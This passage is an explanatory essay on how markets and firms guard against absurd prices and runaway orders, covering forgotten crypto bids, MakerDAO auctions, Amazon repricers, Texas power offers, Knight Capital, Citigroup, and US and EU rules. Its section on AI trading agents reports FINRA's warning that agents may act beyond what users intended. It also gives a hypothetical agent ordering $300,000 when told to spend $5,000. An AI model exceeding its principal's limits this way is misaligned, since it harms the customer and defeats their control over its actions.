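Some of the people who placed those bids may have hoped to buy cheaply in a crash, in which case the orders worked as intended, six years later. Others may have been trying out the website with a token amount. A bid can also become extreme unintentionally. If a buyer bids 10% below the market and the price then rises to nine times its earlier level, his unchanged bid is 90% below the market.

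Old sell orders are less likely than old bids to survive a rising market. Suppose somebody in 2019 offered to sell a currency at five times its price and forgot about it. If the price later rose ninefold, a buyer would have taken that offer on the way up, and the seller would have missed the rest of the gain. Bids that were too low to trade would have stayed in the book while the price moved further above them. So after a long rise, the oldest orders tend to be very low bids, and a seller who trades against them in a crash gets a very poor price.

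Some traders saw a price of exactly zero on their screens, which Binance attributes to a separate fault. It had recently reduced the number of decimal places in the smallest permitted price change for some currencies, including IOTX. On a screen that shows three decimal places, a price of 0.0004 appears as 0.000. According to *Updates on Tick Size for Multiple USDⓈ-M Perpetual Futures Contracts (2025-10-17)* (2025), a notice about futures that Binance issued a few days later, orders already in the book keep their original precision after such a change. If the market for the currencies themselves works the same way, a bid of 0.0004 from 2019 could still be filled after the website had stopped displaying the fourth decimal place.

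Nobody sold IOTX for zero, but the collapse was real. People on other exchanges sold it at a small fraction of the price, which headlines about a "display issue" make easy to miss.

Binance's compensation was mostly for tokens other than ATOM. Shome reports that the company paid $283 million for losses connected with USDe, BNSOL and WBETH, which are supposed to keep a stable value relative to another asset. USDe, which should be worth a dollar, fell to $0.65. The $283 million therefore doesn't show how much people lost by selling ATOM to a forgotten bid.

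Nearly all of this comes from Binance, which was facing accusations of market manipulation when it gave its explanation. The explanation is plausible, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. Binance has also stood by it. The Defiant's *Binance Introduces Spot Price Guardrails in Post-Crash Overhaul* notes that the documentation for the exchange's 2026 price-range rule again lists long-standing limit orders as a contributing cause. But much less detail is public than for the 2010 crash, where investigators could match individual orders with the quotes they traded against.

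### A duty to quote and a missing expiry date

In both crashes, the extreme bids had no effect until the ordinary ones disappeared, and then automatic sellers reached them within minutes. The bidders gained and the sellers lost, which helps explain why nobody had cleared the bids away. Losing money on a forgotten order teaches a trader to check his orders, but buying ATOM for almost nothing gives him no reason to.

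Binance contained some of the damage. Its futures market values traders' positions at a "mark price", which leaves out or discounts abnormal trades, so a sale of ATOM at almost nothing shouldn't have wiped out everyone who had bet on ATOM with borrowed money. But a single abnormal trade can trigger a stop order that uses the last sale price, because that price isn't filtered.

Stub quotes and forgotten orders need different remedies. Applying the American 8% band to everyone on Binance would have removed the forgotten orders, but it would also have banned sensible bids, such as one from an investor who had deliberately offered to buy ATOM at half its current price. The band makes sense for market makers because they accept a duty to quote in exchange for privileges. Ordinary investors have no such duty, and in a crash their low bids may be the best a seller can find.

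An expiry date would suit the forgotten orders better. If Binance had cancelled every order after 90 days unless its owner renewed it, a bid from 2019 could have survived to 2025 only if its owner had repeatedly chosen to keep it. An investor who still wanted to buy ATOM at half price would have had to renew the order four or five times a year. The same rule would have done nothing about stub quotes, because the market makers hadn't forgotten them. They had to keep a quote in the book every day, and their software would have posted the same one-cent bid again the next morning.

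## Auctions and repricing software without a floor or ceiling

People typed in the stub quotes and the old limit orders. But software can also produce an absurd price that nobody entered, if its designers set no minimum or maximum because they expected competition to keep prices sensible.

### Ether for nothing

MakerDAO is a lending system run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. A borrower locks up cryptocurrency, usually ether, as collateral and receives Dai, a currency meant to stay close to one dollar. The system can't check the borrower's credit, so it requires ether worth at least 150% of the loan. If the ether's value falls below that, anyone can trigger a liquidation, in which the system seizes the ether and auctions it to recover the loan plus a 13% penalty.

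On 12 March 2020, during the market panic over COVID-19, ether fell from $194 to $111, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*. Suppose a borrower had locked up 50 ether at $194 and borrowed 5,000 Dai. The system could seize his ether once the price fell below $150. If it did so at $130, the ether was worth $6,500, and the auction had to raise 5,650 Dai.

Kjäer (2021), in *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO’s Liquidation System*, describes a two-phase auction. Bidders first offer rising amounts of Dai for all 50 ether, until someone offers the full 5,650. They then compete by accepting less and less ether for that same payment. A winner who settles for 45 ether, worth $5,850, makes $200, and the borrower gets 5 ether back. In March 2020 the auction closed if ten minutes passed without a better bid.

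These rules capped Dai bids but set no meaningful minimum. That rarely mattered, because trading firms' bots, called keepers, competed for the profit. Kjäer found that about 97% of the 626 ether auctions before the crash covered the debt.

The crash set off 4,447 auctions, and only about four firms were bidding. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes what happened to each firm. The MakerDAO foundation's bot had technical trouble and couldn't bid for hours. Another firm ran out of Dai because every bid tied some up and it couldn't replace it fast enough by selling the ether it won. The other two firms began bidding almost nothing.

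The smallest possible bid was a billionth of a billionth of a Dai. A rival could have beaten it by offering ten Dai for ether worth $6,500, so such a bid makes sense only if nobody else is likely to reply in time. The Ethereum network was overloaded that day, and transactions were slow and expensive. A keeper that expected to be outbid also had little reason to pay a high fee to place a bid.

The research company Whiterabbit counted 1,462 auctions that ended this way, according to ForkLog. The winners got about 62,800 ether, worth about $8.3 million. In the example, the borrower keeps the 5,000 Dai he borrowed but loses the 5 ether he should have got back, and the system never recovers its loan. MakerDAO put its total shortfall at about 5.4 million Dai.

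Zero bids won only about half of the auctions that failed to cover the borrower's debt. Kjäer counts 4,094 ether auctions on 12 and 13 March, of which 1,210 covered the debt. In roughly 1,400 of the rest, the winner paid something but less than the borrower owed, so a minimum bid of one Dai would have made no difference.

### A failure that people could watch but not stop

The people who governed MakerDAO held a scheduled call that day while the auctions were running. The notes, MakerDAO's *Episode 77* (2020), record someone asking whether $0 was a valid bid and being told that it was, and that "someone is getting a lot of ETH for free". One participant proposed a minimum bid of about half the market price. A colleague thought they could add one fairly quickly, but changes to the system took effect only after 24 hours. They could have shut down the whole system, but several of them considered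 that worse. Otherwise, they could only try to find more bidders.

Another auction in the same system did have a starting price. When MakerDAO is short of Dai, it creates and sells new MKR, the tokens that give their holders a vote. On the day of the crash, the rules set a minimum of 50,000 Dai for 250 MKR, or 200 Dai each. If nobody paid that within three days, the price would drop by about 20%. The system eventually sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, about 253 Dai each. The designers had considered weak demand for MKR, but apparently not an ether auction in which few people could bid.

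Borrowers asked for compensation, arguing that they had accepted a 13% penalty, not the loss of everything. In September 2020, MKR holders voted on ten options, and "0% compensation" won with 65%, according to Turley's *Maker Votes to Not Compensate Black Thursday Victims*. Compensation would have come from newly created MKR, diluting the voters' own holdings, so the result is weak evidence about what was fair.

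MakerDAO first responded by lengthening the bidding window from ten minutes to six hours. This gave rivals time to reply but tied up each bidder's Dai for longer, and a shortage of Dai had been part of the problem. A later version therefore capped the amount of debt that could be under auction at once.

In 2021 MakerDAO replaced the rising auctions with ones in which the price starts slightly above the market and falls until someone accepts it, as described in *Maker Governance Votes on ETH and WBTC Collateral Integration with Liquidations 2.0*. If the price falls too far, the auction has to restart. In an example in MakerDAO's *Liquidation 2.0 Module*, an auction that starts at 1,200 can't sell below 720. A lone bidder can therefore still get a discount, but can't get the ether for nothing. The drawback of this floor is that if nobody bids, the ether stays unsold and may lose more value.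 ChainSecurity's *MakerDAO Liquidations 2.0 Security Audit* notes that bidders can also borrow the money and repay it within a single transaction, so they no longer need their own stock of Dai.

### What an auction gains over a fixed discount

Aave, a competitor of MakerDAO, doesn't auction seized ether but sells it at a fixed 5% below the market price. Tian and Zhu compare the two methods in *Liquidation Mechanisms and Price Impacts in DeFi* (2025), a Bank of Canada working paper. When several buyers want the same ether from Aave, they compete by tipping whoever decides which transaction goes first, so the borrower gains nothing from the competition. At a MakerDAO auction they compete on price, and the average discount was 1.8%. At a better price, less ether has to be sold to repay each loan. The market price of ether fell by an average of 0.01% when MakerDAO liquidated a loan and by 0.054%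 when Aave did.

In their model, the advantage reverses when taking part is expensive. Auctions offer higher expected profits, so they attract more buyers, who liquidate more loans. If taking part is cheap, buyers liquidate nearly every eligible loan under either method, and auctions do better because they get a better price. If it is expensive, the extra liquidations outweigh the better price, and auctions push the market down further. The model doesn't predict zero bids, and it assumes that buyers can borrow freely, which the keepers of 2020 could not. But it suggests that how well an auction works depends on how easily people can join it, and in March 2020 joining became much harder within hours.

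A fixed discount also sets a floor. At 5% off, 50 ether worth $6,500 can't sell for less than $6,175, even if there is only one buyer. The discount costs $325 per sale, compared with $117 at the average auction discount. On these figures, the auction is cheaper as long as fewer than about one lot in thirty sells for nothing. On 12 and 13 March, more than one lot in three sold for nothing.

### A biology book for $23.7 million

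In April 2011, a researcher in the lab of Berkeley biologist Michael Eisen wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed fifteen used copies starting at $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how he watched the prices and worked out the cause.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore raised both prices by nearly 27% (0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.268). Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the more expensive copy's starting price as $2,198,177.95, and ten rounds of increases bring that almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

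| Rounds | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

Both rules make sense on their own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't have it and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Each program based its price on the other's, as if that price reflected the book's value, and neither had a maximum.

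The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. A climb from about those prices to the peak would have taken 51 rounds, or around seven weeks at one round a day. The sellers may have missed a sale or two, but the mistake cost them nothing else, because no one would buy the book for $23.7 million when a used copy was available for $35.54.

Prices can also spiral downwards. If both sellers had undercut each other by profnath's factor, a $100 book would have reached one penny after about 2,700 rounds. This would take more than seven years at one round a day, but four weeks if the programs repriced every 15 minutes.

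### Everything for a penny

On the evening of 12 December 2014, a software fault cut the prices of many goods on Amazon's UK site to a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) traces the fault to RepricerExpress, a tool that independent sellers used to keep their prices competitive. Its maker advertised it as "risk free and safe in every way".

The wrong prices appeared between seven and eight o'clock, and buyers found them immediately. One seller quoted by Expert Reviews received more than 3,500 penny orders in under three hours. He feared Amazon would suspend his account if he cancelled them, and he would go bankrupt if he sent the goods, which included mattresses. Judith Blackford, who ran a shop called Kiddymania, put her loss at about £20,000 in City AM's *Amazon glitch sparks sales bonanza for 1p items*. She had asked Amazon to cancel the orders,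 but it was still sending out her stock and charging her fees.

Amazon said it had cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014). The cancellations helped only sellers whose goods were still in the warehouse. Go2Games, a video game retailer, had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. The total loss is uncertain because most of the figures come from upset sellers speaking within days of the event.

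The book was mispriced for much longer than the penny items, and by a far larger amount, yet the error did almost no damage. An excessive asking price drives buyers away, so the seller has time to notice. A price that is far too low attracts even people who had no interest in the goods. Engadget quotes a buyer who said she had just bought an incense holder she didn't need. The seller loses more with every order until the stock runs out or someone intervenes.

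### When the buyer has to accept

A high price is harmless only if the buyer can refuse it. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's power grid, buys extra electricity every fifteen minutes to balance supply with demand. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough, then pays all the sellers it chose the price of the most expensive offer it accepted.

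Hurlbut, Rogas and Oren describe how sellers exploited this in *Protecting the Market from ‘Hockey Stick’ Pricing*. On 24 February 2003, one company offered 114 megawatts at prices up to $148.96 per megawatt-hour, and one more megawatt at $990. On a graph, the offer is nearly flat and then rises sharply at the end, like a hockey stick. The seller risks very little, because on an ordinary day it just fails to sell one megawatt.

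That day an ice storm hit Texas, and many power stations couldn't get enough natural gas. ERCOT needed every megawatt on offer, and its rules prohibited operators from considering the price. *Market and Reliability Issues Related to the Extreme Weather Event* (Gauldin, Greffe and colleagues, 2003) reports that offers of $990 for a single megawatt set the price in 28 fifteen-minute intervals over two days.

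With about 4,000 megawatts on offer, ERCOT was buying around 1,000 megawatt-hours per interval. At $990 per megawatt-hour, that cost $990,000, compared with $500,000 if the highest offer had been $500. The last megawatt supplied a quarter of a megawatt-hour but added $490,000 to the bill, and most of the money went to sellers who had made ordinary offers. At one o'clock on the second afternoon, the $990 offer disappeared and the price fell to $500, although ERCOT was still buying everything it could get. Hurlbut and colleagues estimate the total cost at $17 million or more, and perhaps $37 million including the effect on related markets. The high prices also contributed to the bankruptcy of an electricity retailer.

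The two companies that routinely made offers like the $990 one told investigators that the rules allowed them and that an occasional windfall improved a plant's long-term profits. They expected ERCOT to ignore the offer on almost any given day but were happy to be wrong, so it wasn't quite a deterrent threshold. The carelessly chosen number was the market's own price ceiling of $1,000, about eighteen times the previous week's average price. The ceiling hardly ever mattered, and when it did, the price was already just below it.

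Generating companies opposed a stricter limit, arguing that high prices during shortages encourage investment in new plants. Hurlbut and colleagues accept that this is partly true, so the Texas regulator chose a limit that depends on the other offers and applies only when ERCOT has to buy all the electricity on offer. The limit is 1.5 times the price at which ERCOT could have bought 95% of that electricity. In a typical case with a hockey-stick offer, the 95% price was $171, so the limit would be about $257. The seller of the last megawatt would still get $990, but only for that megawatt, which costs ERCOT about $250 per interval. If fuel is expensive and the 95% price is $700, the limit would be $1,050, which is above the old ceiling, so the rule changes nothing and the highest offer still sets the price for everyone.

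## Runaway trading programs and limits inside the firm

The Texas grid operator paid $990 for electricity because its rules required it to ignore the price. A trading firm can do the same by accident. A program that sends orders to an exchange will keep buying at any price unless it has a built-in limit on the price, the quantity or the total spent. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both had such limits, but their programs far exceeded them, and both firms lost a lot of money.

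### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The faulty program was a router. It split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Power Peg would now keep sending child orders after the parent was complete, but that did no harm while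 nobody used it.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to the router's servers over several days but missed one of the eight, and Knight didn't require a second person to check. The flag now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

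Between about 8 a.m. and the market open at 9:30 on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

If a customer wanted 500 shares, a correct server bought 500 and stopped, while the eighth kept buying. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million, or about 7% of their combined value.

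Knight's own trading probably caused much of that loss. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10%. A firm that pushes a price up by buying has to sell later, when its buying no longer supports the price.

The router did have a price check. It wouldn't buy at more than 9.5% above the best offer at the time the parent order arrived, or sell at more than 9.5% below the best bid. But the check didn't apply to orders that customers had sent before the market opened, for the day's first auction, and these included all 212 orders. Even if it had covered them, it would have limited only the price of each trade, not the number of trades.

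### A $2 million limit with no effect

When Knight's systems couldn't match a trade to a customer's order, they put the shares in a holding account called the 33 Account. The account had a $2 million limit, which was strict for a firm of Knight's size. The unwanted shares went straight into this account, and at an even pace they would have passed the limit in under a second. But nobody had connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so passing it didn't stop the orders.

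Knight relied instead on people watching a monitoring screen. The screen didn't display the limits, so viewers had to know them already. It raised no alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but they couldn't quickly tell which source was responsible because the account collected shares from several.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a natural step because it had gone into use that morning. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

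A connected limit would also have needed to count orders that were still waiting to trade. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these ignored such orders. Suppose a group with a $2 million limit holds $1.9 million of shares and has ten buy orders of $100,000 outstanding. It is within its limit, but if all ten trade, it will hold $2.9 million. A program that sends thousands of orders a second can far exceed such a limit before the first trades show up in the total.

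A smaller loss the year before had given Knight a warning. After a weekend test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate real quotes on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index, and the trader entered 58 million as the number of units by mistake. Because each unit was worth more than $7,600, the form created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets.

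The trader checked the total, but in a field that needed a price from an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of -1, and the field showed -58,000,000. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value, but the trader had already found the expected number.

Citigroup's order system had hard and soft limits, which the regulators call "blocks". A hard limit stops an order, while a soft limit warns the trader, who can override it. The basket of orders set off 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of British banks and large investment firms, lists 65 hard limits among them. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling through the list.

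One soft limit, set at $100 million for the total value of the basket, was meant to catch this mistake. But it also depended on the missing market data, so instead of the total it displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", and this message was at the bottom of the list. A second window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

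| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system didn't accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They could still trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed a strange position on another screen at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 9:10, about 14 minutes after sending them. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and lost $48 million. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The damage could have been much worse if the trading program had not been spreading the sales over the day.

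The hard limits stopped more than half the basket by value, but the main one allowed up to $2 billion for each stock. The intended orders averaged about $166,000. The mistaken ones averaged $1.3 billion, which was still below that limit, so most of them passed. Under that limit alone, a basket of 349 stocks could have reached almost $700 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, most recently $4 billion, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have prevented the accident. Citigroup added it there eleven days after the accident and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. These limits are still high enough that a trader who accidentally typed an extra zero and tried to sell $580 million would probably trigger only a soft limit.

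The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA on the case.

### Why nobody notices a bad limit

Knight's $2 million limit was low enough but not connected to anything, while Citigroup had connected its limit but set it far too high, at $2 billion. Both faults are easy to miss because a limit nobody expects to reach gives no sign of whether it works. If it never stops an order, that may be because all the orders were fine, the limit is too loose, or somebody has switched it off.

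Citigroup had an example of the last kind a year before the big accident. In January 2021 its technicians turned off some checks in one system because another system already carried them out. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, price and volume. In May a program began sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock, and it had created more than a million by the time staff stopped it. An exchange noticed the problem first. Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the disabled checks sent no alerts.

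Limits also loosen over time. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. The threshold was 5% until March 2020, when staff raised it to 15% because COVID-19 had made markets volatile. That was sensible, since a 5% threshold would have interrupted many legitimate trades. But nobody reviewed the setting again until after the 2022 accident, during which the control suspended only 8 orders. If the higher threshold had expired after three months, somebody would have had to justify keeping it.

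The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders using a different Citigroup system had changed its maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed. Only 31 of these changes were increases, so most probably did no harm. Still, a limit that traders can change whenever they like works much like a soft limit.

Soft limits are useful because firms sometimes need to place unusually large orders, and a person can tell an intentional large order from a mistake. But this works only if the person reads the warning. After a minor incident at Citigroup in 2020, a trader explained that the warning window appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. Closing it was therefore a normal part of placing an order. An internal audit that year found that managers in the region didn't monitor whether traders had good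 reasons for overriding soft limits.

The people watching the trades did no better. The team that normally monitored this kind of order was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about very large orders. Its staff were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later.

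### What US brokers must block

The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Investors generally reach an exchange through a broker, so the rule makes brokers responsible for the orders that pass through them. It covers orders a broker places with its own money, orders it places for customers, and orders customers send themselves using the broker's identification.

A broker needs automatic controls that refuse an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total credit or capital limit. The controls must also refuse an order that looks like a mistake, because its price or size is unreasonable or it seems to duplicate another. The broker must control these limits itself rather than leave that to the customer. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

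The first requirement would have made the limit on the 33 Account binding if Knight had tied the account to a firm-wide limit. The second might have stopped the router sooner. The SEC points out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A program that buys 5,000 shares for a customer who wants 500 would fail that test immediately.

Knight had been subject to the rule for more than a year, and its staff believed that it complied. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but they hadn't asked what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small next to the $460 million loss, so it adds little incentive for a firm that thinks clearly about its own interests, and a firm that believes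 an accident is impossible won't worry much about either.

The rule doesn't prescribe the numbers, so a broker can have a working limit that is set too high to ever block an order. Suppose a customer usually trades $200,000 of shares a day and the broker's limit for him is $50 million. A faulty program could trade 250 times his normal amount before the broker refused an order. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, was still finding firms with unreasonable credit and capital limits and no record of why they had chosen them.

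### Hard limits and kill switches in the EU

EU law requires similar controls from firms that use algorithms to trade. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explains how it interprets these rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing isn't binding, but national regulators can use it when they inspect firms. It followed a joint review of firms' controls that began after the May 2022 European market fall, which coincided with Citigroup's sales.

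A firm needs five kinds of limit for each financial instrument it trades by algorithm, unless it can justify leaving one out. They cover an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages sent to the exchange, and how often a strategy can repeat without a person stepping in. The last limit is aimed at programs like Power Peg. ESMA also expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, since each of Knight's child orders could look normal by itself.

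These limits must be hard, and ESMA doesn't count a limit as hard if a trader or the trading desk can override it. Traders also mustn't get around a limit by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Any change to a limit must involve the firm's risk and compliance staff. Soft limits are optional but strongly recommended, and they are set at lower thresholds so that the trader gets a warning first. ESMA suggests that overriding a soft limit should take some effort, such as retyping the order details. This would probably have helped at Citigroup, because the trader would have had to enter 58 million again and might have noticed which box it was going into.

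The limits also apply to market makers' quotes, which ESMA describes as binding commitments to buy and sell. A firm therefore can't excuse an unchecked quote by saying it never expected anyone to trade on it.

ESMA also expects firms to test their limits before using them and again after an accident or a major change in the market. They should count how often each limit is triggered and use the figures when they review it. A limit that hasn't been triggered in three years may be broken, so it is worth checking in a test system with an order that should trigger it.

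If the limits fail, the last resort is a kill switch. EU rules require trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. ESMA lists this among the possible responses when a firm's monitoring detects unexpected trading. The trader in charge and a risk team that doesn't report to the trader must both do that monitoring in real time.

A kill switch can't reverse trades that have already happened, so its value depends on how soon somebody presses it. People have reasons to hesitate. Knight was executing orders for many customers, and disconnecting from the market would have interrupted all of that business over a fault it might have fixed in a minute. Stopping can also be risky. If a firm has sold something to a client and is halfway through buying shares to cover the sale, the kill switch leaves it half covered. And when many firms stop at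 once, as in May 2010, other traders lose the bids they were relying on.

These costs are easier to weigh before an emergency. A firm could decide, for example, that a router will disconnect automatically once it has traded 10% more shares than customers ordered. This rule would sometimes disconnect a working router because of a counting error. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its router ran, so it could have afforded quite a few mistaken shutdowns.

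British firms follow a version of the same rules. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate limits at all of them. Many enforced the limits on an internal server, which stopped any order that broke one from leaving the firm. But some firms hadn't made clear who was responsible for a limit, some compliance staff didn't understand how the controls worked, and some testing covered too few market conditions. The FCA asked two of the firms for formal assurances that they would improve, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The sample was small and the review relied heavily on the firms' self-assessments, but the results are much better than Knight's record would suggest.

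### Orders written by AI agents

Some firms now let AI agents trade. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) includes agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and carry out transactions, with varying amounts of human oversight. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track an agent's decisions and restrict its actions. This guidance adds no new requirements, and FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

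ESMA takes a similar view. It notes that some firms use AI to produce trading signals, which conventional software then turns into orders, often with no human involved. It asks that these firms, when setting their limits, consider the full range of signals the AI might produce.

Many firms seem to have done little of this so far. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88% of the finance professionals they surveyed had no working system for governing AI agents. The survey was a LinkedIn poll open to anyone, so the exact figure is unreliable. Aldridge and Krawciw also looked at 75 large US money managers whose regulatory filings disclosed AI use, and only 24 reported a formal policy.

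Aldridge and Krawciw argue that conventional limits are necessary but not enough, because they restrict what a program may do without detecting whether its behaviour has changed since the firm tested it. A program could make a thousand bad trades of $5,000 each without breaking a $10,000 limit on order size, though a limit on total losses would eventually stop it. Hard limits also have the advantage of simplicity, since they work without anyone having to understand why the program is placing a trade.

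FINRA's guidance covers agents that brokers use themselves. When a customer's agent sends the orders, the market access rule still requires the broker to apply its limits, because the rule covers every customer's orders regardless of who or what wrote them. ESMA says explicitly that a firm that gives clients direct access to an exchange must apply its own limits to all their orders, separate from any limits the clients set. Only the firm may change the firm's limits.

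But a broker sets its limits by how much credit and risk it can accept, which may have little to do with what the customer wants. Suppose a customer has $400,000 in her account and tells her agent to spend no more than $5,000 on a certain stock. If the agent misreads this and orders $300,000 worth, she has the money to pay and the order may be too small to disturb the market, so the broker's controls could let it through without breaking any rule. Unless she can set a hard $5,000 limit at the broker, where the agent can't change it, her limit is only an instruction to the agent.

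## Price bands, trading pauses and cancelled trades

If an order gets past a firm's own limits, the exchange can still refuse to fill it at an extreme price, pause trading in that stock for a few minutes, or cancel the trade afterwards. US exchanges relied heavily on cancelling trades in May 2010. Since then, they and their regulator have shifted most of the protection to safeguards that act before a trade happens.

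### Bands around a recent average

Since 2013 the main protection in US stock markets has been a scheme called limit up-limit down. It gives each stock a price band, a range around a reference price outside which nobody may trade. The limits are:

price band = reference price × (1 ± percentage)

The reference price is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%, and at most once every 30 seconds. The percentages below come from the *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), which the LULD Operating Committee, the exchanges' committee for the scheme, submitted to the SEC.

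| Previous closing price | S&P 500 and Russell 1000 stocks, and some funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the percentages double, except for stocks above $3 in the right-hand column.

Suppose shares in a large company have been trading at $40.00, and the bands are $38.00 and $42.00. If heavy selling pushes the lowest ask down to $38.00 and nobody buys, the stock enters a "limit state". If any of the shares offered at $38.00 have been neither bought nor withdrawn after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes.

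On Cboe's exchanges, a one-cent bid can stay in the order book but won't execute unless the price bands move far enough to include it, according to the company's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. A 10% band around $10.00 would have protected the investor who sold 800 shares into a thin order book about as well as a limit order, because the exchange wouldn't have sold his last 200 shares below $9.00.

The averaging also fixes the weakness in the 2010 safeguards at BATS and Nasdaq, which allowed a sale at one cent once the best bid had fallen that far. A five-minute average would still have been near $40 at that point.

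Bands slow a fall but don't prevent it. If half the trades in the last five minutes were at $40 and half at $38, the average is $39, and the lower band moves down to $37.05. The price has to be able to move because the company may have lost value, but this also means that sustained selling can push the price down a lot in ten minutes.

In 2025 the scheme produced 97,195 limit states, and about one in nine led to a pause. On more than a million other occasions, either the best bid was below the lower band or the best ask was above the upper band, while the other quote was inside the bands. The committee considers these much less important, because nobody can trade against the quote that is out of range. In 2010 a market order arriving at such a moment would have traded against that quote.

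### Binance's wider band

Binance adopted its own price band after the October 2025 crash, in which sellers traded against bids placed years earlier. The Defiant reports that the exchange announced the rule on 7 April 2026 and began rolling it out gradually a week later.

In an example from Binance's *Price Range Execution Rule*, trades must take place between half and twice the reference price. With a reference price of $4, a market order to sell would trade with any bids down to $2, and any unfilled remainder would expire. A forgotten one-cent bid would stay in the book unfilled. An investor who had deliberately bid half price could still buy, which a band as narrow as the American ones would prevent.

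Binance sets the limits when an order begins to trade and keeps them until the order finishes, so a huge order can't lower its own floor. The next order may face a lower floor, because the reference price can be a moving average of Binance's own trades. In October 2025 that average would have been falling while other exchanges still quoted much higher prices. The rule therefore allows other reference prices, such as an average from four outside data providers or a price an employee sets by hand.

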